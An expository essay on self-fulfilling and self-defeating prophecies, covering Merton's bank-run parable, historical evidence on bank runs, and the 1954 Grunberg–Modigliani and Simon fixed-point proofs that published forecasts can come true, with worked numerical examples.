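# Self-fulfilling prophecies and public predictions: Merton, Grunberg and Modigliani, and Simon as forerunners of performativity

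## Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy

A self-fulfilling prophecy is a belief or prediction, false at the outset, that leads people to act in ways that make it true. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), an essay in *The Antioch Review*, where he compared a comet with a bank. Predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit, but a rumour that a bank is insolvent can lead depositors to withdraw their money and so ruin the bank. Merton thought it was peculiar to human affairs that a public statement about a situation becomes part of the situation. This is a problem for anyone who forecasts what people will do, and in 1954 economists asked whether a forecast could still be right once it was published. Merton's idea is also a forerunner of work on performativity, the influence of a theory, model or prediction on the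 thing it describes.

### The Last National Bank

Merton started from a sentence by an older American sociologist, W. I. Thomas, which he called the Thomas theorem: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." Thomas meant that people respond to what they think a situation means as well as to its objective features, and that their response has effects even if they are mistaken. Taken alone, this is a fairly weak claim, because the belief need not come true. If a family moves out of a house because they think it is haunted, the move has real consequences for them, but it does not make the house haunted. Merton was interested in the narrower case where the consequences make the belief true.

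Merton's example is an invented bank in 1932. The Last National Bank is doing well, and a good part of its assets are liquid. One Wednesday morning its president, Cartwright Millingville, notices some two dozen men from the local steel plant and mattress factory queuing at the tellers' windows, though they are usually paid on Saturday. They have come to withdraw their savings because they believe a rumour that the bank cannot meet its debts. Merton does not explain where the rumour started. More anxious depositors join the queue, each trying to withdraw their savings before it is too late. By the end of Thursday the bank is insolvent, though it had been sound on Tuesday. Its stability had always depended on depositors' confidence that it would keep its promises, and the rumour replaced that confidence with the belief that it could not.

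Merton defined the self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" that makes the false idea come true. The definition requires a belief that is false at the outset, behaviour that would not have occurred without it, and an outcome that fits the belief. In his example of a bank run, if the bank had already been insolvent, the rumour would have been an accurate warning. If the depositors had been about to withdraw their money anyway, the rumour would have made no difference, and if the bank had survived the withdrawals, the rumour would have remained false.

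The outcome also hides the error. Someone who said on Wednesday that the bank was insolvent can point to its locked doors on Friday. The bank would also have closed if the warning had been correct, so the closure doesn't show whether the warning was true when it was made, and most people will conclude that the prophet was right all along. Merton called this a "reign of error". He could stipulate that the bank in his story was sound, but a historian can't do that for a real bank that failed.

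Merton thought this pattern was common. A student who is convinced he will fail an exam worries instead of studying, and fails. Two governments that are convinced war is inevitable respond to each other's "defensive" measures by building up arms until they have enough to fight a war, and then they fight it.

In a footnote, Merton also described the reverse case, the "suicidal prophecy", now more often called the self-defeating prophecy, in which a prediction leads people to act in ways that make it false. He set it aside in 1948, but he had discussed it in his 1936 article "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action". His example there was Karl Marx's prediction that wealth would gather in fewer hands while the mass of workers sank further into misery. Socialists spread the prediction, and workers who took it seriously organised and bargained collectively. In Merton's account,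 this slowed the developments Marx had forecast.

### Union exclusion and the limits of education

Merton used the bank example to introduce his main subject, race relations in the United States. His central case is a white trade unionist who wants to keep Black workers out of the union but does not consider himself prejudiced. The unionist cites as facts that Black workers have recently come from the unindustrial South, know nothing of collective bargaining, take jobs below the going wage and break strikes. Merton granted that many Black workers did break strikes after the First World War, but he attributed this to their exclusion from the unions, which also kept them out of a large range of jobs. Thousands were out of work and took the jobs that employers facing strikes offered them. The unionist then saw their strikebreaking as confirmation of his view. As evidence that the exclusion had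 led to the strikebreaking, Merton noted that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from industries whose unions had since admitted Black members.

Merton argued that breaking a circle that begins with a false belief requires changing the institutions that keep producing evidence for it. He thought that telling people the truth was hopeless as a main strategy, though education could help at the margin. Teachers share the prejudices of their communities, and he asked how long one who did not would keep a job in Alabama or Mississippi. He also pointed out that a paranoiac does not give up a delusion on being told that it has no basis.

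One of Merton's examples was a housing project in Pittsburgh, half Black and half white, that he was studying with Patricia Salter. Only one in twenty-five of the white residents had expected relations between the races to run smoothly, while one in five had expected serious trouble. Three quarters of the most apprehensive later found that the races got along fairly well. The prophecy of trouble could easily have fulfilled itself but did not, and Merton attributed this to how the project was set up and run.

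Merton's other example returns to banks. By his figures, an average of 635 American banks a year suspended operations during the 1920s. In the four years around the Crash of 1929, the average was 2,276. In the twelve years after the government set up the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which guarantees deposits, and passed other banking laws, it was 28. He thought the number fell because depositors no longer had a reason to run on their banks, not because they had become wiser.

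### Biggs's stricter definition

Merton never quite says how to tell a self-fulfilling prophecy from the many cases in which a belief and an outcome merely agree. Michael Biggs, a sociologist at Oxford, supplied a test in a handbook chapter, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2011). It begins with a causal sequence:

1. X believes that Y is p.
2. X therefore does b.
3. Because X does b, Y becomes p.

For example, X could be a teacher who believes that a pupil, Y, is highly able (p). The teacher sets Y harder work and shows Y more warmth, and Y ends up doing well. The prophecy is self-fulfilling only if Y actually becomes p. If the teacher only imagines the improvement, that is confirmation bias.

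To an observer, a self-fulfilling prophecy looks the same as an ordinary correct judgement, in which a teacher notices that a pupil is gifted and the gift produces the results. Biggs separates the two by asking what would have happened if the belief had been different. The teacher's belief made the difference only if the same pupil would have done badly under a teacher who expected little.

Researchers can run this comparison in schools. They pick pupils at random, persuade the teacher that these pupils show special promise, and test everyone at the end of the year. Biggs cites a pooled analysis of such experiments in which, under the most favourable conditions, the chosen pupils scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on IQ tests than the rest, enough to put 63% of them above the median of the control group. These experiments show that the effect can occur, but not how often it occurs in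 ordinary classrooms. There, the teacher must already hold a false belief, and teachers' expectations match their pupils' earlier results fairly well.

The counterfactual is also why Biggs writes "false or arbitrary" where Merton wrote "false". Suppose police attack an unruly crowd because they believe it is violent, and the crowd fights back. There may be no fact about whether the crowd was peaceful before the police charged, so their belief may not have been false when they formed it. But if the police had held back, the crowd would have gone home. The belief was arbitrary in the sense that a different belief would have created a different reality.

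Merton's own main case does rather badly on this test. Merton had argued that white Americans thought Black Americans intellectually inferior, spent little on their education, and then cited the poor results. Biggs asks whether changing that belief, with all else the same, would have produced equal schools. He suspects not, and thinks the belief was more of a rationalisation for hatred and fear. The same doubt applies to the unions. Black strikebreakers disappeared after unions admitted Black workers, which is decent evidence that exclusion had caused strikebreaking (the step from 2 to 3), but does not show that a belief about strikebreaking had caused the exclusion (the step from 1 to 2). Merton himself gives grounds for this doubt later in his essay. He describes how Americans condemned Black people for supposedly achieving too little and Jews for achieving too much, and concludes that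 discrimination does not result from what its targets do. If so, correcting a belief about what they do might have changed very little.

Biggs adds a criterion that he takes to be implicit in Merton: at least some of the people involved must misread the cause, thinking their belief reflects how things already were when in fact it made them so. This rules out conventions such as driving on the left. Each British driver keeps left because they expect the others to, which helps make the expectation true. But drivers know that this is why they keep left, and they change sides when they get to France. The counterfactual is also hard to state, since one would have to say how many drivers must change their minds at once.

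The bank run fits this criterion less well than Biggs suggests. He attributes runs to unequal risks, since a depositor loses little by withdrawing money from a sound bank but may lose everything by leaving it in a doomed one. A depositor who reasons this way need not misread anything. Even someone who understood that the withdrawals alone were ruining the bank would want to withdraw before the others did, which is perhaps the best argument for Merton's view that enlightenment is not enough.

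### Runs on real banks

Merton's parable skips a step. Withdrawals drain a bank of cash, but each payment also cancels a debt of the same size, so a queue alone cannot make a solvent bank insolvent. Something has to destroy value on the way. Economists usually find the loss in the bank's loans, which are worth less once the bank has to sell them in a hurry or hand them to a receiver. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Failures*, set out a simple version. A bank holds cash $C$ and loans $L$ against deposits $D$, and $D$ is larger than $C$. Left alone, the loans pay back $\theta L$. If withdrawals exceed the cash, a receiver takes over and the loans bring in only $(1-\rho)\theta L$. A run can ruin a solvent bank when

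$$\frac{D-C}{L} \le \theta < \frac{D-C}{(1-\rho)L}.$$

For example, a bank might have 20 in cash, 90 in loans and 100 in deposits, and receivership might destroy a fifth of the loans' value. If the loans would otherwise be repaid in full, the bank is solvent, with 110 to cover 100 in deposits. In a run, the first 20 of withdrawals use up the cash, the receiver collects 72 from the loans, and the depositors still owed 80 lose a tenth of their money. Anyone who expects a run therefore has reason to join it. If nobody expects one, nobody has a reason to withdraw, and the bank survives. Each belief confirms itself, so "arbitrary" describes them better than "false". A rumour can confirm itself in this way only if the loans are worth between 80 and 100. Below 80 the bank would fail anyway, and above 100 even the receiver could pay everyone in full. The historical question is therefore how many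 failed banks were within that range.

Runs could shut sound banks temporarily. Biggs cites a study of the panic of 1893 that found no way to distinguish the banks that suspended withdrawals and later reopened from those that came through unscathed. But he found little evidence that runs often caused solvent banks to fail permanently.

The work closest to Merton's story concerns the Chicago bank panic of June 1932, which Biggs treats as the setting of the parable, though Merton names no city. In *Contagion and Bank Failures During the Great Depression*, Calomiris and Mason (1994) found that the banks that failed already differed from the survivors at least six months before the panic, in their stock prices and the make-up of their debts, among other things. The timing matters for the reign of error because a run may itself have produced the evidence gathered after a failure, but it cannot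 have affected share prices from the previous December.

Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz shared Merton's view. They held in 1963 that "self-justifying" runs had destroyed many illiquid but solvent banks in the Depression, and Friedman later called the Bank of United States, which failed in December 1930, a "perfectly good bank". Later scholars disagreed. Correia and colleagues recount that the bank had lent heavily on real estate in a falling market and used fraud to hide its weakness, and that examiners knew of the problems well before it failed.

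Evidence from a longer period supports the same conclusion. For *Failing Banks*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) assembled balance sheets for some 37,000 American banks from 1863 to 2024, more than 5,000 of which failed. Among failures before deposit insurance, they could predict those that involved runs about as well as those that did not, which would be unlikely if rumours struck banks at random. Receivers of failed national banks collected, on average, assets worth only 75% of what the banks owed. How many of these banks had been solvent before a run depends on how much value the failure itself destroyed, which nobody can observe. Correia and colleagues calculate that runs on solvent banks account for 8% of failures before deposit insurance if failure destroyed no value, and 22% if it destroyed a fifth of the bank's value. They regard both assumptions as extreme. Under either assumption,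 Merton's account fits some bank failures, but only a minority.

The discussion so far starts from banks that failed. *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) used large language models to search digitised newspapers for runs, including those that banks survived. It identified 3,984 runs on individual American banks between 1863 and 1934. In 2,074 of them, a little over half, the bank did not fail. The paper also identified 53 runs on national banks that newspapers blamed on a specific piece of misinformation or confusion. In Los Angeles in 1910, a crowd gathered to see a famous boxer deposit his money at the Merchants National Bank, and other people mistook the crowd for a run and started one. Depositors ran on the First National Bank of Minneapolis after newspapers confused it with a bank in Memphis and reported that it had suspended.

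These cases are about as near to Merton's parable as history is likely to get.

| Type of run on a national bank | Rise in the chance of failure that year |
|---|---|
| All runs | 38 percentage points |
| Runs blamed on misinformation | 11 percentage points |
| Runs blamed on misinformation, banks in the strongest third | none |

The numbers are evidence against the parable, but weaker evidence than they appear. Eleven per cent of 53 is only about six banks. A run is also included in this group only if a newspaper called the story behind it false, which editors were presumably more willing to do when the bank survived. After a failure the rumour looks like a sound warning, for the reason Merton gave, so some runs that fit his parable may have been counted as ordinary runs. Newspapers did describe at least one failed bank, the First National Bank of Clovis, New Mexico, as the victim of a "false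 rumor", in January 1924. But it is a poor example of the parable, because examiners rated all its assets as doubtful and its depositors got back only 29 per cent of their money.

The case against Merton is weakest for the Depression, when he set his story. For the years up to 1928, examiners blamed runs or illiquidity for fewer than 20 of more than 2,000 failures. Illiquidity has a larger role in Federal Reserve records for 1929 to 1933, and Correia and colleagues find that more banks failed at the height of the Depression than one would expect from their earlier balance sheets. Contagion may be one reason. But examiners at the time judged the failed banks' assets to be very poor, so the underlying losses were probably still the larger cause.

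Sound banks survived runs mostly by taking measures that Millingville never tries. They paid out conspicuously (sometimes with cash delivered by the truckload), borrowed from other banks, or raised new money from their owners. In 639 of the runs that did not end in failure, the bank closed for a while and reopened, often after an examination of its books. Calomiris and Mason likewise credit cooperation among solvent Chicago banks with averting unwarranted failures in 1932. Merton had written that the self-fulfilling prophecy operates only in the absence of deliberate institutional controls. These measures were controls of a kind, though most were carried out by bankers rather than governments. The history therefore weakens his example more than his argument. A rumour could close a healthy bank for a time but seldom destroyed it, largely because of arrangements of the sort he recommended.

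His suspension figures should be treated with more caution. Biggs cites an estimate that the deposit insurance some states introduced before the federal scheme halved the number of suspensions due to runs in the 1920s, but runs caused only a small proportion of all suspensions. Most of that decade's 635 suspensions a year would have happened even without runs, so much of the fall to 28 must have had causes other than calmer depositors. Part of the fall may even have been undesirable, since Correia and colleagues note that insured deposits can keep a failing bank open longer than it should be.

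## Can a published forecast still come true? The proofs of 1954

The self-fulfilling prophecies Merton described begin with an error, but even a careful forecast may change what people do and so turn out wrong. Oskar Morgenstern, an Austrian economist who later wrote the founding book of game theory with the mathematician John von Neumann, thought in 1928 that this made economic forecasting impossible. In 1954 two papers showed that his conclusion was too strong.

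### Morgenstern's regress

Morgenstern wrote *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting") during a stay at Harvard, where the Harvard Economic Service was issuing business forecasts based on three statistical curves. He thought the economy was too complex for such regularities. He also objected, among other things, that economic samples are too small and too mixed for statistical induction. Robert Leonard (2010), in *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the Creation of Game Theory*, remarks that Morgenstern contradicted himself in making these further objections. Antholz (2006), in *Geschichte der quantitativen Konjunkturprognose-Evaluation in Deutschland*, a history of how German forecasts have been checked, quotes Morgenstern's verdict that forecasting with economic theory and statistics is "grundsätzlich unmöglich" (impossible in principle).

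Better data might answer some of these objections, but not the one about publication. Twenty years before Merton compared a comet with a bank, Morgenstern drew a similar contrast between astronomers' forecasts and economists'. He held that any widely accepted economic forecast "sets up reactions which doom it to failure" (translation given in the historian Walter Friedman's *Fortune Tellers*, 2014). For example, a government that believes a forecast of recession may spend more and so prevent the recession. This is a self-defeating prophecy. Morgenstern rejected the argument that such a forecast still did some good, writing that a forecast that does not come true is "entirely worthless" (quoted in Lenel, Köster and Fritsche's introduction to *Futures Past*, 2020).

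Allowing for people's reaction, the obvious remedy, leads to an endless series of corrections. The forecaster works out how people will respond to the forecast and publishes a corrected version, but people then respond to that version, which needs a correction of its own.

Morgenstern illustrated this with Sherlock Holmes's flight from Professor Moriarty. Holmes is on a train to Dover and can stay on it or get off early at Canterbury. Moriarty, who is about as clever as Holmes, has to guess which he will do. If Moriarty expects Dover, Holmes should get off at Canterbury, but Moriarty can work that out, and Holmes can work out that he will. Morgenstern called this an insoluble paradox and thought it would be worse in an economy, where many people are guessing about one another.

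The regress proves less than he thought. A forecaster who keeps correcting a forecast may never reach one that would still come true once published, but such a forecast could exist. If it does, the forecaster might be able to calculate it and publish it at the start.

### Grunberg and Modigliani's market

In *The Predictability of Social Events*, the economists Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) distinguished between private and public predictions. A private prediction is kept from the people it concerns, so it cannot affect the outcome. A public prediction is announced to them, and they may change their behaviour because of it. Grunberg and Modigliani asked when a public prediction can come true even though it has changed the course of events.

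Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, describes their model, which is a market for an ordinary commodity. A system of equations determines the price, and its solution is the correct private prediction. Suppliers have to decide how much to produce before they know what price they will get, so they rely on an expected price. If someone publishes a forecast $P$, it affects what suppliers expect, which affects how much they produce, which affects the price $p$. The whole chain can be written as

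$$p = R(P).$$

The reaction function $R$ gives the outcome that follows when forecast $P$ is published. The forecast is correct if $R(P) = P$, which makes $P$ a fixed point of $R$.

Suppose the price of a crop is 100 minus the number of units grown, and the number of units farmers grow equals the price they expect. This year they expect 70, so they grow 70 units and the price is 30. A forecaster who understands the market can correctly predict 30, as long as no farmer hears the forecast. If farmers hear and believe a forecast $P$, the reaction function is $R(P) = 100 - P$.

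| Published forecast | Units grown | Price |
|---|---|---|
| None (farmers expect 70) | 70 | 30 |
| 30 | 30 | 70 |
| 70 | 70 | 30 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |

Publishing a forecast of 30 makes farmers cut back, and the price rises to 70. If the forecaster responds by publishing 70, farmers grow too much and the price falls to 30. The forecaster can alternate between the two forever, which is Morgenstern's regress. But a forecast of 50 comes true, because farmers who believe it grow 50 units, and that quantity sells at 50.

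The correct public prediction (50) differs from the correct private one (30), which is what the price would have been if the forecaster had kept quiet. Publishing the forecast raises the price by 20, to the predicted 50. The farmers also do better, at least in the sense that they get the price they planned for.

No forecast of where Holmes will get off the train can come true if he hears it. If he is told Canterbury, he goes on to Dover, and if he is told Dover, he gets off at Canterbury. He has no option in between, whereas a price can settle between 30 and 70, and the 1954 proofs depend on this difference.

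### Simon's election

Herbert Simon, an American political scientist and economist, considered the same problem for opinion polls in "Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions", also published in 1954. Palacio-Vera regards both papers as responses to the discussion Merton started. But Perdomo (2025) notes in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that Simon said he had learned of the problem from Friedrich Hayek.

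A published poll may cause a bandwagon effect, in which voters move towards the candidate who is forecast to win, perhaps because they like to be on the winning side. It may also cause an underdog effect, in which they move towards the candidate who is forecast to lose. Either way, a poll that correctly measured voters' intentions before publication can be wrong about how they vote.

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) presents Simon's argument as a drawing exercise. The horizontal axis of a square is the published forecast of a candidate's share of the vote, from 0 to 100%, and the vertical axis is the share the candidate actually gets. On the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, the forecast equals the result. A point on the left edge marks the result if the forecast is 0, and a point on the right edge marks the result if the forecast is 100%. A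 line drawn from the first point to the second without lifting the pencil or leaving the square starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. It must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true.

Simon's proof holds whether the curve slopes up (bandwagon), slopes down (underdog) or rises and falls. He did not need to know which effect was stronger, or even to assume that voters responded consistently.

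### The theorem

The general result is that if $R$ is continuous and maps a closed, bounded interval $[a,b]$ into itself, there is at least one forecast $P$ in the interval for which $R(P) = P$. Continuity means that the outcome never jumps, because a small enough change in the forecast changes the outcome by as little as one likes. "Into itself" means that any forecast between $a$ and $b$ leads to an outcome between $a$ and $b$. Vote shares meet this condition automatically because they lie between 0 and 100%. For prices, an economist has to argue that there is a floor and a ceiling, which in the farm example are 0 and 100.

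The proof takes a few lines. Define

$$g(P) = R(P) - P,$$

which is the amount by which the outcome exceeds the forecast. At the lower end, $R(a)$ cannot be less than $a$, so $g(a) \ge 0$. At the upper end, $R(b)$ cannot be more than $b$, so $g(b) \le 0$. If either is exactly zero, that end of the interval is a fixed point. Otherwise $g$ is positive at $a$ and negative at $b$. Since $R$ is continuous, so is $g$, and by the intermediate value theorem a continuous function that goes from positive to negative must be zero somewhere in between. At that point $R(P) = P$.

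Both 1954 papers used a more powerful tool, the fixed-point theorem of the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. It is needed only when a forecast consists of several numbers that affect one another, such as the prices of wheat and maize, or the vote shares of three candidates. Each number then has its own gap between outcome and forecast, and the gaps must all be zero for the forecast to come true. The intermediate value theorem can show that each gap is zero at some forecast, but not that they are all zero at the same one. Brouwer's theorem covers this case because it guarantees that a continuous function from a closed, bounded, convex set into itself has a fixed point. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The possible vote shares of three candidates, for instance, form a triangle, which is convex.

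The theorem guarantees that a correct forecast exists, but as Perdomo points out, the 1954 papers did not address how to find one efficiently. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, took up Grunberg and Modigliani's question for a whole economy with uncertain outcomes, where a forecast can only be statistically correct. He found that such a forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

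### A candidate with 55%

With numbers, one can see how far a correct public forecast departs from the private one. Take an invented candidate who would win 55% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Suppose there is an underdog effect, so that for every point by which the forecast exceeds 50%, the candidate loses 0.4 points:

$$R(P) = 0.55 - 0.4(P - 0.5).$$

Publishing the private forecast of 55% would reduce the candidate's share to 53%. The forecast that comes true satisfies $R(P) = P$, which gives $1.4P = 0.75$, so $P$ is about 53.6%. For a bandwagon effect of the same strength, the minus sign in front of 0.4 becomes a plus. Then $0.6P = 0.35$, and $P$ is about 58.3%.

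The regress is harmless here. Suppose the forecaster ignores the algebra and publishes each result as the next forecast, while voters' underlying preferences stay the same.

| Round | Forecast and result, underdog effect | Forecast and result, bandwagon effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% → 53.0% | 55.0% → 57.0% |
| 2 | 53.0% → 53.8% | 57.0% → 57.8% |
| 3 | 53.8% → 53.5% | 57.8% → 58.1% |
| Fixed point | 53.6% | 58.3% |

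Each round removes 60% of the remaining error, because voters respond to a one-point change in the forecast with a change of only 0.4 points. The farmers responded one for one, which is why those forecasts kept cycling. If they had responded more strongly still, each correction would have missed by more than the one before, even though the forecast that comes true would still have existed. Morgenstern's endless chain therefore results from a particular way of searching for a forecast.

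In both versions the correct forecast has the candidate winning, but publishing an incorrect one can make the candidate lose. With the underdog effect, a forecast of 65% reduces the candidate's share to 49%, and the candidate loses an election they would have won without a published forecast. With the bandwagon effect, a forecast of 35% also reduces the share to 49%. This second forecast is wrong about the share by 14 points, but it is right that the candidate loses, and only because it was published. Most people care mainly about who wins, and on that question the forecast is a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense.

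### Back to private prediction

Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the major difficulties of predicting social events are "those of private predictions". To make a correct private prediction, the forecaster needs to know how people's expectations affect what they do. Someone who also knows how a published forecast affects expectations knows $R$ and can solve for the fixed point. Publication makes the calculation longer, but on this view it doesn't rule out a correct forecast if a correct private one was possible. The forecaster must know a great deal, including how far people will believe the forecast.

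Small forecasting mistakes may matter more than this suggests. Palacio-Vera describes how the economist Kurt Rothschild extended the analysis in 1964 to a farm market over many seasons. If the market was stable and the public forecasts were perfect, the price swings shrank until the price settled at its equilibrium, but it never settled if the forecasts were imperfect.

Palacio-Vera also argues that Grunberg and Modigliani's conclusion holds only for some groups. His own model contains "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. If a group has enough hermits, a correct public prediction is possible whenever a correct private one is. If everyone is a tracker, a correct public prediction may be possible even when a correct private one isn't.

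The bank from the previous section illustrates this. Its loans are worth enough to repay depositors in normal times but not in a forced sale. An outsider cannot tell whether the bank will survive, since that depends on what depositors come to believe. But if they fully believe an announcement that it will survive, they leave their money in the bank, and it does. An announcement that it will fail would also come true if fully believed, because depositors would withdraw their money. Publishing makes the prediction easier, but only because the forecaster is now choosing the outcome.

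### How strongly polls move voters

The theorem holds for reactions of any size, so pollsters can't use it to judge how much to worry. That depends on the slope of $R$, which is hard to measure. In the invented election, voters reacted quite strongly, yet the uncorrected poll was wrong by only two points, which is less than the margin of error of about three points in a perfectly conducted poll of a thousand people.

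Recent psychological work suggests that the two effects have different causes. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, attribute the bandwagon effect to heuristic processing, meaning quick judgement by rule of thumb, and the underdog effect to concerns about fairness. They also note that published estimates of each effect's strength differ. If both effects occur in the same electorate, they partly cancel out, and the slope of $R$ measures only their net effect. A slope near zero could mean that voters ignore polls, or that many are moving in opposite directions.

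Published polls may have produced an underdog effect in the Dutch election of May 1986, but this is hard to establish. *The influence of opinion polls on the outcome*, a paper from the market research association ESOMAR, reports that polls four or five days before the vote gave the governing coalition a considerable chance of winning fewer than 75 of the 150 seats. The coalition won 81, and the paper counts the published polls among the main factors. That would make them a self-defeating prophecy, but there was no comparable electorate that had not seen the polls, and voters can change their minds in the last days of a campaign for many reasons. The whole surprise also came from one party, the Christian Democrats of the popular prime minister, Ruud Lubbers, which took votes from all the others. Sympathy for a losing government should presumably have helped its coalition partner too, but that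 party did no better than forecast.

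## What the proofs assume, and the objections to each premise

The earliest dispute about the 1954 theorem concerned a premise that its proof doesn't have. The theorem does follow from its actual premises, so critics have also asked whether those are ever true. Grunberg and Modigliani thought that they normally are. Harel (2026) reports in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* that the sociologist Richard Henshel suggested in 1995 that the theorem might be logically perfect and yet apply to nothing.

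### Convergence

In 1963 the philosopher Roger Buck agreed with Grunberg and Modigliani that publication was no special obstacle to prediction, but he misread their argument. He pictured a forecaster who publishes a forecast, sees it fail, corrects it for people's reaction and publishes again. He thought a correct forecast was possible if these corrections converged on some value. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), Grunberg and Modigliani called this an "admittedly tempting mistake".

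In the farm example, a forecast of 50 comes true, but the corrections cycle between 30 and 70. Convergence also depends on how the forecaster makes the corrections. In the same market, a forecaster who moves only halfway from the failed forecast to the resulting price gets from 30 to 50 in one step.

Convergence isn't sufficient either, unless $R$ is continuous. Suppose the outcome is always half the forecast, except that a forecast of exactly 0 produces an outcome of 1. Starting from 1, the corrected forecasts are ½, ¼ and so on towards 0, but a forecast of 0 is wrong.

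Buck's condition does matter to a forecaster who doesn't know $R$ and can only learn about it by publishing forecasts and watching them fail. The 1954 proofs assume a forecaster who can calculate the correct forecast before publishing it.

### Votes, prices and other jumps

Critics have attacked the premise of continuity more than any other. The Norwegian mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected in 1982 that vote shares are not continuous. Harel gives the example of a town with ten voters and two candidates, where a candidate's share can only be 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. Aubert distrusted borrowed mathematics in general. In an essay excerpted in MacTutor's *Karl Aubert on mathematical modelling*, he wrote that in many academic circles there was "no better way to impress or silence a colleague" than to cite a deep theorem.

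Simon returned to the question in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997), fifteen years after Aubert's attack. The cosmologist John Barrow revived the objection a year later in his book *Impossibility*. The economist Steven Durlauf reviewed the book in *Taking it to the limits* (Times Higher Education, 1998) and replied that Barrow had missed the point. Simon wanted to show that there is no logical inconsistency in a published poll being accurate, and Durlauf thought this conclusion held whether or not votes are continuous. Barrow answered in a letter that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices".

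Barrow is right about the theorem, and Durlauf's defence preserves little of Simon's result. A single example is enough to show that a published poll can be accurate, such as an electorate of ten voters who ignore polls. Simon had proved the much stronger claim that a correct forecast exists however voters react, as long as they react continuously.

Most of this stronger claim still holds if the forecast only has to be approximately correct. If the forecast and the result are counted in whole votes, and raising the forecast by one vote changes the result by at most $m$ votes, then the gap between result and forecast changes by at most $m+1$ votes at each step. The gap is zero or more when the forecast is zero, and zero or less when the forecast gives the candidate every vote. So either the gap is zero at some forecast, or it changes sign between two neighbouring forecasts, and the better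 of those two misses by at most $(m+1)/2$ votes. If $m$ is 1, some forecast is right to within one vote. With ten voters, one vote is ten percentage points and could decide the election, but with a million voters it hardly matters.

Rounding causes a similar problem. Two other critics, Øfsti and Østerberg, pointed out in 1982 that newspapers print polls in round numbers and that voters treat 42.9% as 43%. In the invented election with an underdog effect, the forecast that comes true is about 53.6%. If a newspaper rounded this down and published 53%, the candidate would get 53.8%, which rounds to 54%. If it published 54%, the candidate would get 53.4%, which rounds to 53%. No whole-number forecast comes true even after the result is rounded, but both of these miss by less than a point.

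Approximation does not help if the reaction itself has a large jump. Suppose that

$$R(P) = \begin{cases} 0.6 & \text{if } P < 0.5,\\ 0.4 & \text{if } P \ge 0.5.\end{cases}$$

If a candidate gets 60% of the vote when the forecast is below 50%, and 40% otherwise, no forecast can be correct. The curve of the actual vote against the forecast jumps over the diagonal, where the two are equal, so there is no fixed point. The best available forecast is 50%, which misses by ten points, and every other forecast misses by more and predicts the wrong winner.

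A jump like this requires many people to change their behaviour at the same point. If some voters desert a candidate who is forecast 48% and others hold out until 55%, the total changes gradually even though each voter switches abruptly. But many voters could well share a threshold of 50%, because that is where losing becomes winning. Henshel's example was a shop that charges $39.99 because many customers would refuse to pay $40. An institution can also create a threshold by rule. Perdomo mentions school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted chance of success is below a fixed cut-off, so a tiny difference in the prediction can change what happens to a student.

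Only downward jumps in $R$ can rule out a correct forecast. If a higher forecast never lowers the outcome, as with a pure bandwagon effect, the curve can jump up but not down. It then cannot get from above the diagonal to below it without meeting it, so a correct forecast exists even if $R$ is discontinuous. Downward jumps can occur when people react against the forecast, as underdog voters and farmers avoiding a glut do.

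In the extreme case, people want the forecast to be wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani conceded that no public forecast could then succeed. They compared the situation to a game of matching coins in which one player must show his coin first, but they doubted that it mattered in practice. Harel thinks they dismissed it too quickly and imagines wheat growers under a price cap. An official forecasts how much they will grow, and they grow less to discredit him and get the cap raised. Harel suggests that this may help explain why shortages often follow price controls, but he admits that firms would hide such a strategy. The growers benefit from the shortage itself, though, so the example doesn't quite fit. If the official forecast the shortage, they would still have reason to cause it, and his forecast would be correct.

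### What the forecaster has to know

Even if a fixed point exists, the forecaster can't find it without knowing how many people will believe the forecast. Suppose half the farmers ignore the forecast and still expect a price of 70, while the other half believe it. Farmers then grow $35 + P/2$ units in all, and the price is $65 - P/2$. The forecast that comes true is now about 43.3 instead of 50.

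| Share of farmers who believe the forecast | Forecast that comes true | Price if the forecaster publishes 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| A quarter | 38 | 35 |
| Half | 43.3 | 40 |
| Three quarters | 47.1 | 45 |
| All | 50 | 50 |

If a forecaster publishes a forecast of 50 on the assumption that everyone will believe it, and only half do, the forecast misses by ten. The mistake may also lead fewer people to believe next year's forecast, which changes the correct forecast again. Palacio-Vera concludes that forecasters may never learn the correct forecast even if it exists. He adds that a decentralised market was supposed to be attractive mainly because no authority had to gather so much information.

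Grunberg and Modigliani thought that anyone who can make a correct private prediction must already know how people form expectations, and so can work out how they will react to a public forecast. But a forecaster could make the private prediction of 30 by asking farmers what they were planting. The survey would show that they expected 70, but not what they would do on hearing a forecast of 50. Similarly, opinion pollsters can measure how people intend to vote without a theory of how a published poll would change their minds.

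Some reactions may be impossible to know in advance. Harel imagines a physicist who announces that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days and that no existing technology can stop it. An engineer reads the forecast and invents one that can. Nobody could have included the invention in $R$ beforehand. Harel grants that inventions can make private predictions fail too, so the example doesn't refute a theorem that assumes private prediction is possible. But here the announcement prompted the invention, and in that respect publication does make forecasting harder.

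Imperfect forecasts can also keep a price from ever settling at its equilibrium, as they did in the farm market of Rothschild's *Cobweb Cycles and Partially Correct Forecasting* (1964).

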